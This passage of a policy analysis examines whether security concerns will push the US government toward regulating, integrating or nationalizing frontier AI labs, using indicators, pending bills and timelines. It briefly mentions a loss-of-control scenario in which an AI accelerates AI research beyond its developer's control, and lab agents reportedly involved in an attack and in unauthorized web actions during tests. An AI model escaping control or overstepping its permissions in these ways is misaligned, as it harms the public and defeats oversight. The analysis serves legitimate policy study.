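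He finds the argument in both government and industry. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz contrasted beating China through innovation with burdening developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country might otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law. OpenAI wrote to the White House that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

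Abiri thinks a weaker version of this dynamic exists in China. In 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to require licenses for all generative AI services before launch, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. Deliberations in Beijing are secret, so he infers motives from public statements and changes in the drafts.

The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

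- **A lasting lead.** The speed gained by dropping rules has to produce an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy.
- **Costly rules.** Regulation has to slow innovation substantially.
- **A net gain in security.** The lead has to be worth more than the dangers that the missing rules would have reduced.

Abiri rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He argues, partly by analogy with environmental standards for cars, that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. And he expects deregulation to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

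His evidence on the lead is the most open to challenge. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in dangerous skills, and his figures predate Mythos. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* still judged in June that Chinese open models were only slightly behind. By contrast, Zvi wrote in December as though American labs' closed models had a large lead. The analogy with cars is also loose, because it leaves out the risk that a country six months behind could lose a war.

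But a president can still believe a false argument. If enough officials believe the three assumptions, a security scare can reduce control even if Abiri is right about all of them.

### When each effect should prevail

Security language should increase government control when officials fear what a particular American system will do or who will get it, and can act without slowing every lab. The Fable 5 order met those conditions. It applied to one company's models and, on paper, cut off only foreigners. Limits on chip exports also meet them, since officials can present the limits as a way to stay ahead.

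Security concerns probably reduce state control when officials mainly fear that a rival will get ahead and the proposed measure would delay American labs in general. The May draft of the executive order met that objection, as did calls for guardrails in September. A scenario model that only measures how often officials mention national security would not distinguish this fear from fears that increase control, so it would predict the wrong effect for one of them.

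A Chinese breakthrough could therefore push Washington toward a national project, as Aschenbrenner expects, but officials who still trusted private competition to win could just as well respond by removing the remaining rules on the labs. Deregulation seems the more likely first response as long as several American labs are close to the frontier. The case for takeover would become stronger if the labs fell behind anyway or refused to work with the military.

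A theft of model weights is ambiguous in a different way. It raises the fear of a rival's lead, but the obvious response is to tighten security at the lab, which barely slows research. Officials might take over part of the lab's security and, at the same time, remove limits on what it trains.

This account would be wrong if security concerns led Congress or the president to impose a general limit on AI training while China accepted none. It would also be wrong if officials repeatedly ignored dangerous flaws in individual products when restricting those products would have barely reduced the American lead.

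### A worked example with invented numbers

These scenario models rarely attach numbers to their steps. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Using hazard rates can show how much a model depends on shocks. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose officials can already block a lab's releases (conditional permission) but do not yet direct any of its work (operational integration). Each quarter has a 15% chance of a shock, such as a theft or a major cyberattack. The chance of moving to operational integration is 20% in a quarter with a shock and 3% in a quarter without one.

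The average hazard weights the two rates by how often each applies:

0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × 20% = 2.55% + 3% = 5.55%

The chance of avoiding the move in any one quarter is then 94.45%. Avoiding it for two years means avoiding it eight times in a row, so the chance that it happens at some point is:

1 − 0.9445⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.633 ≈ 37%

| Chance of a shock each quarter | Average hazard | Chance of the move within eight quarters |
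|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | About 22% |
| 15% | 5.55% | About 37% |
| 30% | 8.1% | About 49% |

Shocks account for a little over half of the average hazard in the middle row, but integration still happens more than a fifth of the time without them. Integration in a year without a shock would therefore not show that the model was wrong. Two people who disagree about the 15% might also agree on everything else.

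The response to a shock matters as much as how often shocks occur. If officials were half as likely to act after one, with a hazard of 10% instead of 20%, the middle figure would fall from 37% to about 28%. With a 15% chance of a shock each quarter, the chance of at least one in two years is 73%. A model can therefore consistently show that a serious incident is likely but that government direction of the labs' work is not.

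The example treats shocks as unrelated, but one hack may reveal a flaw that leads to five more. If shocks cluster while their average number stays the same, the chance of integration falls because more two-year periods have no shock. In an extreme case with the same average, there is a 15% chance that every quarter has a shock and an 85% chance that none does, and the two-year chance of integration drops to about 31%. If the first shock causes additional ones, the average rises and the chance of integration can rise too.

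A lab could also reach the same stage by other routes. Congress could require embedded evaluators, or a struggling lab could accept government staff in return for money. If such routes added two percentage points to the hazard each quarter, the chance of reaching the stage within two years would be about 47%. A lab might also skip the stage, for example if the government took it over in an emergency.

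The 37% figure is the chance that integration occurs at least once. Officials could later reverse it, as Commerce did with the Fable 5 order. If the chance of reversal were 10% each quarter after integration began, the chance that it is in place at the end of two years would be about 26%. The constant rates are another simplification, since winning a lawsuit could make every later attempt easier for the government.

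More seriously, the calculation assumes that every shock pushes toward control. If some shocks make officials want to give the labs more freedom, the hazard in those quarters could fall below 3%. A better version would use separate rates for shocks caused by a dangerous American product and those caused by a Chinese advance.

### Feedback between Washington and Beijing

US government control of AI can also create some of the pressure for more control by alarming Chinese officials, whose response gives Washington a reason for another measure.

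Labs can contribute to this with their own rhetoric. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. Convincing descriptions of catastrophic military uses from the company strengthen the case for American controls on China and give Beijing more reason to see American labs as part of a national security project. A lab could argue for safety governance without arguing for an American advantage, but it might then lose support in Washington, where the lead over China is the more popular cause.

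Some controls should calm a rival instead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes its labs limit what their models can do in biology. It may act only to protect its own citizens, but the rule also makes other countries safer. Stronger protection for model weights may have a similar effect by keeping them from terrorists, even if the purpose is to stop China from copying them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to biological weapons, which states gave up for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty.

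The loop could also end in sabotage. In one scenario Barnett and Scher describe, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. This works only if each side can see and disrupt the other's progress. If government control brought heavy secrecy around a lab, it would weaken this arrangement and make the rivalry less stable.

In the hazard example, feedback means that the 15% is not fixed. Each new measure could raise the chance of a shock in later quarters, or lower it if the measure removes a shared danger. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. It would help to know whether a Chinese measure closely follows an American one and responds to the same technology, though this could also happen because both governments are reacting to the same new model.

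### Causes that a security model may mistake for its own

Officials may choose a measure before they make the security case for it, although the causal chain assumes that the security concern comes first. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials threatened a security designation about a week before Emil Michael signed the memo on the risk. When a legal power requires a security finding, officials who want to use that power have a reason to make the finding, even if their original concern was something else.

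The courts disagreed about the reason for the designation. The appeals court found that it resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq. Judge Lin found retaliation on essentially the same facts. It is therefore unclear whether the episode should count as a security measure. The June executive order raises similar doubts. The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño warned that the administration could use a government role in choosing early users against companies it is in conflict with, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

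Concern about jobs is another possible cause of state control. Representative Lori Trahan's proposals, quoted in Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, would accredit private organizations to work inside frontier labs and check their safety practices. They would also strengthen cyber defenses and make employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. If the package passed because voters were angry about layoffs, the checks inside the labs would seem to support the security model, even though security concerns might have added few votes. The talks about profit sharing through public stakes in the labs could likewise give the government shares with little reference to a security threat.

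Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they doubt that a light-touch approach is stable in the long run. They may well be right, but growing involvement would not show whether military or economic importance was the cause.

Labs have their own reasons to want rules. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits and whistleblower protections. A year earlier it had asked for a voluntary partnership. The Decoder attributes the change to both real safety concerns and business interests, since compulsory reviews favor rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

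A fear for humanity can also look like a concern for national security, though it leads to different policies. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this kind of appeal "macrosecuritization" because it is about protecting the human species rather than one country. A unilateral American pause would greatly increase government control, but it would count against Cheng and Katzke's model.

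What leads officials to lift a measure can help separate these causes. They should loosen control once the stated danger has gone if their motive is security, but fixing the danger should make little difference if they want money, jobs or obedience. Commerce lifted the Fable 5 order after Anthropic improved its safeguards, which fits a security motive, but Anthropic also made wider promises then, and officials may have been waiting for those. There is even less evidence about the Pentagon's designation, because Anthropic has never accepted the contract clause that started the dispute.

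## Indicators and timelines

Officials' motives are hard to verify, but many of their measures leave public traces, such as rules, contracts or job advertisements. Observers can use these traces to test the scenario models if they decide beforehand which ones would count as evidence.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator should appear early enough for the forecast to be useful. A government takeover of a lab would be obvious, but it would come too late to serve as an indicator. Budget requests and job advertisements appear months earlier but are easier to misread. For example, a lab that advertises for engineers with security clearances could be starting a classified version of its main model or just serving one more military customer.

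Rival models should also give an indicator different probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, an observer gives a single national project a 20% chance and gradual control 80%. Labs then require security clearances for their researchers, which has perhaps a 90% chance of happening under a single project and 85% under gradual control. Multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 4 by 90/85 raises her estimate for the single project from 20% to only 21%. An order that reserved most American AI chips for one lab would be much stronger evidence. If its chance is 40% under a single project and 4% under gradual control, her starting odds would rise tenfold, to 10 to 4, and her estimate to 71%. By this test the export order on Fable 5, though dramatic, was weak evidence because both models allow for it.

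An indicator's threshold has to be fixed beforehand. "Government staff inside labs" could mean a tester who visits for a week or an official who can read every employee's messages, and a supporter of the gradual model could count whichever came first. The threshold should also include a minimum duration if officials are likely to reverse their decision.

### Where the indicators stood in early December 2026

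| Stage | Indicator | Where to look | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory incident reports | Statutes, Federal Register | A lab faces a federal penalty for not reporting | No; officials are considering it |
| Visibility | Mandatory pre-release testing | Statutes, Federal Register | Releasing an untested frontier model is illegal | No; testing is voluntary on paper |
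| Conditional permission | Blocked release | Company statements | Officials keep a model off the market for six months | No; Fable 5 was offline for 18 days |
| Conditional permission | Approval of training runs | Statutes, license terms | A lab needs federal consent to start a run | No; a draft bill would allow limits on development |
| Operational integration | Security clearances for lab staff | Job advertisements, contracts | Staff need a clearance to work on general-purpose models | No public case; Anthropic has held a facility clearance for government work |
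| Operational integration | Government staff inside labs | Budgets, company statements | Officials have access that the lab can't withdraw | No public case; Anthropic has promised its own staff to work with government testers |
| Operational integration | Classified research | Budgets, contracts | The government directs the training of a classified frontier model | Unclear; Anthropic has made a version of Claude for security agencies |
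| Operational integration | Allocation of computing power | Orders, cloud companies' filings | An official decides who uses a frontier cluster | No public case; Anthropic has agreed to set some aside |
| Operational integration | DPA orders | Court records, filings | A lab or its cloud supplier receives a priority order or allocation | Threatened in February but not carried out |
| Takeover | Voting shares or board seats | Securities filings | Officials can choose most directors or veto major decisions | No known stake; OpenAI has discussed giving 5% |
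| Takeover | End of separate development | Model releases | The leading labs train under one command | No; they still release competing models |

A lack of public evidence is more informative for some of these indicators than for others. Officials have to publish a general testing rule before they can enforce it, and a listed company such as Anthropic would have to tell shareholders about a large government stake. Clearances, classified training and DPA orders could remain hidden for much longer, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence that they haven't happened.

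Access to the labs is the indicator closest to meeting the threshold. Zvi reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. These are outsiders whose access depends on the company's consent, so they give the government no control. A law that embedded federal employees as evaluators would meet the threshold.

Legal thresholds can also miss informal control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new bill requiring a license before release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the table understates the government's power.

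### Bills that name nationalization

Two Senate texts would have the Energy Department study nationalization as one response to artificial superintelligence. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days to set up mandatory tests of the most powerful models, and companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no action since.

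The other text is Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft released on March 18, 2026. The Cairo Review quotes its reference to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had been working with the White House on the draft. That doesn't show that anyone there wanted this clause, since the 291-page draft also covers copyright, chatbots and children's safety. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation lists the nationalization study among the provisions it thinks would permanently damage American technological leadership.

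A study is only a weak indicator of a takeover, but these texts could still matter in an emergency, when officials tend to use whatever is already written. A finished study with a legal plan and a cost estimate would be a stronger indicator. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill expires with this Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Newer proposals don't need the word "nationalization" to give officials more power.

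| Proposal | Main power for the government | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Evaluators inside labs, and a power to block releases | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A license before release | New in the Senate |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A power to block dangerous models, with testing by outside organizations | No Republican sponsor yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Incident reports and shutdown orders | In a House committee since July |
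| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Approval of AI companies and of high-risk systems | Framework only |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three and note that it is the only one with a Republican backer. It would let the government's testing center limit how fast a lab's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. In practice, the center could ban fully automated AI research. That would extend conditional permission to activity inside the lab, as Amodei proposed in November, but would not require consent for each training run.

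Jayapal's plan is broader and further from becoming law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and each charter would last 10 years. Every chartered company's board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Those directors would not answer to the government, so their seats would not count as a step toward a government takeover.

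### Could officials detect a trigger in time?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the government's handling of an AI emergency into three steps. In detection, officials receive information about the danger. In escalation, someone recognizes its importance and alerts senior officials. In response, the government acts. The paper applies these steps to three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. In the second, a foreign state steals a model's weights. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. Such scenarios can reveal gaps in the government's preparations, but they can't show how often an agency would fail.

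In two of the emergencies, the lab's employees are the first to notice a warning sign. The government would not necessarily have learned of it under Biden's reporting rules, which were then in force. A lab had to share the results of formal safety tests, but researchers who noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary work had no duty to report it. Even if a government staffer heard about it, he might not know whom to call, and his superiors might not understand why an AI that is good at AI research is a security threat.

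Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. They also recommended a hotline staffed by specialists, auditors inside the labs, and emergency drills. Officials would set "red lines" in advance that trigger a response plan, for much the same reason that a forecaster should set thresholds in advance.

Detection inside the labs is arguably worse now than when they wrote, because Trump revoked the reporting rules. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until July 20. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In mid-October, soon after the incident became public, Jay Clayton, who runs the Super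 Intelligence Force, cited it as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

Escalation of problems to government officials has improved. Officials acted on the bypass of Fable 5 within three days of the launch, and the NSA has just urged immediate encryption upgrades after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. But in both cases a company chose to share what it knew, and officials would have more trouble if a lab wanted to hide a problem.

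The proposed reporting deadlines are also long. In the first emergency, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours of detecting it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days just to report an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face, less than two weeks before the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

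California may move faster than the federal government. In *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Jefferson Public Radio reports that a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the state's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also wants labs to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These disclosures would give earlier warning of an AI that is speeding up AI research than anything on the federal list of indicators.

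For now, the government would probably learn quickly about a serious flaw in a product already on sale, because customers, competitors and cloud companies can find it. It would probably learn about a danger inside a lab only when the lab decided to report it or when it harmed someone outside the lab.

### How the models' dates compare

| Model | Deeper involvement begins | Furthest step with a date |
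|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Washington debates a project around 2026/27 | National project under way between late 2026 and 2028 |
| Cheng and Katzke, 2024 | Grows over two to five years, so by 2026–2029 | None; total nationalization is a last resort |
| *AI 2027*, as written | Security staff enter the lab in February 2027 | Joint committee in October 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, at 65% of its pace | About February 2028 | About February 2029 |
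| The Cairo Review, 2026 | Already under way | None; pressures converge in the late 2020s |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion | Nationalization weeks to years later |

The models' dates overlap too much for timing alone to distinguish them. For example, if government security staff entered a lab in 2028, that could fit every model in the table. What happened to the other labs would be more informative, because Aschenbrenner expects them to join one project, whereas Cheng and Katzke expect them to keep competing.

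The dates also depend on different assumptions. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* derive theirs largely from a forecast of AI progress, so an error in that forecast would also shift their political timeline. Cheng and Katzke's range depends more on how quickly officials become worried. The Cairo Review expects the late 2020s to matter because military agencies want frontier models while the labs need the government's help with chips, electricity and permits. Wasil and colleagues count from an event rather than giving calendar dates, so their prediction is useful even to readers who disagree about when that event will happen.

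### The lags of 2026

| Starting event | Government response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April | Executive order on voluntary testing, June 2 | One to two months |
| Anthropic launches Fable 5, June 9 | Export order, June 12 | 3 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 16 | White House Accord, September 29 | 75 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 16 | A binding federal rule on tests inside labs | 141 days by December 4, with no rule |

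The last lag has not ended, and leaving it out would make the government look faster than it is. The lag before the Accord shortens to 70 days if it is counted from OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the attack, which came about five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Officials may already have wanted some kind of agreement before the attack, in which case neither figure measures how long they took to respond.

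Restrictions can come in days because a single department can impose them under existing law by sending a company a letter. The Commerce Department didn't have to hire anyone or define a safe model first. It settled the definition later, while Fable 5 was offline.

Institutions must first reach agreement and then need time to carry it out. Officials fought for weeks over the June order, and the agencies then had 60 days to turn it into a classified benchmark and a procedure. The Accord took one meeting to sign, but participating companies have until January 31, four months after the meeting, to adopt minimum internal standards, CNA reports.

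Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Bills can also be introduced much faster than they become law. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it has been in committee for more than four months.

Officials who face a sudden danger are likely to use an existing power even if it is poorly suited to the problem. The first weeks after a shock are a fair test of a model that predicts restrictions, but too early to judge one that predicts a new agency. A quick order also does not prove that government control will last.

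### Forecasts of control and automated AI research

Wasil and colleagues make the clearest prediction of nationalization, but it is conditional. They write that if the government detected an intelligence explosion, the United States "would likely nationalize AI development" and seek an arrangement with other countries. In the same year, Corin Katzke, one of Wasil's coauthors, wrote with Cheng that total nationalization was unlikely. Both claims can be right if an intelligence explosion is unlikely or if softer measures come first.

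The date when AI research becomes automated matters a great deal. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites a new METR report as part of the growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027 and greatly speed it up. That date is an early possibility, not a best guess. The AI Futures Project's adjusted estimate puts the rapid takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

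An invented example shows how strongly one forecast can depend on the other. Suppose the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 is 40%. The chance of a takeover by then is 30% if automation happens and 2% if it doesn't. The overall chance is:

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 2% = 12% + 1.2% = 13.2%

If the chance of automation is only 20%, the overall figure falls to 7.6%. Two forecasters who agree about how Washington would react could therefore still give very different odds of nationalization if they disagree about the chance of automation.

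AI could also advance faster than the government can respond. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI far surpasses top human scientists within a few days to a few months. This year, the government took three days to impose a restriction but one to two months to order a voluntary process. If AI progressed that fast, only existing powers and plans would be of much use. Even if the president signed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new Congress, most of it would not apply until July 2028, after the earliest date for full automation.

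Wiblin thinks it will take another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, to change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority. He expects the debate afterwards to be much angrier and less technical, and thinks campaigners will rally around a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar already have a bill for a permanent ban. An alarmed government might therefore forbid the most advanced AI work instead of taking it over, and a forecast about nationalization would miss that outcome.

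A betting market or a survey of experts can put a probability on these outcomes, but the number means little without exact wording. "Will the United States nationalize an AI lab?" could resolve as yes after a purchase of non-voting shares and as no after a president took command of every lab by contract. Separate questions with a deadline would be clearer:

- **Licensing:** Will a federal law or rule make it illegal to release a frontier model without government approval?
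- **Stakes:** Will the federal government own at least 1% of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company, Alphabet?
- **Direction:** Will the government order a frontier lab to give it priority over other users of a computing cluster?
- **Takeover:** Will federal officials be able to appoint most of a frontier lab's directors, or replace its chief executive?

The question about government stakes should also exclude shares that a public pension fund buys as an ordinary investment, because those purchases reflect pension managers' interest in stocks rather than a move toward government control.

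### Dates that will test the models

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | California legislators can propose new bills | A state power to shut down dangerous AI |
| December 31, 2026 | Accord companies should have an internal team and an outside auditor | What officials do if a company has neither |
| Early January 2027 | The new Congress begins | Which bills return, and with how many Republican sponsors |
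| January 31, 2027 | Independent board committees should have met | Whether anyone outside the companies sees the results |
| Around February 1, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report | A recommendation for mandatory reporting or testing |
| February 2027 | The theft in *AI 2027*, as written | Government security staff inside a lab |
| End of 2028 | Aschenbrenner's period for the project ends | Whether the leading labs still train separately |
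| August 2029 | Cheng and Katzke's five years end | Whether officials have a lasting veto over some of the labs' decisions |

Auditors chosen by the companies may not be very independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs because they want more work. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials could assign the auditors instead. Federal officials assigning auditors would be a much better sign of growing government control than companies hiring them.

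The Super Intelligence Force's report could favor more regulation or less. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter proposes examining whether labs should be legally required to report security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The report must also cover the dangers of excessive regulation. Clayton has said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", but he also wants to avoid holding developers back. If the Force recommends mandatory reporting and Trump ignores the advice, his own preferences would explain weak federal rules better than a lack of information or ideas.

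*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 House seats. Overriding a veto would therefore take up to 31 House Republicans as well as the 11 Republicans needed in the Senate. Wiblin thinks majorities that large could support narrower measures, such as requiring labs to protect their model weights against theft by China. He also suggests putting money for the government's testing center into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Either measure could increase the government's involvement in the labs while Trump continued to reject general limits on AI.
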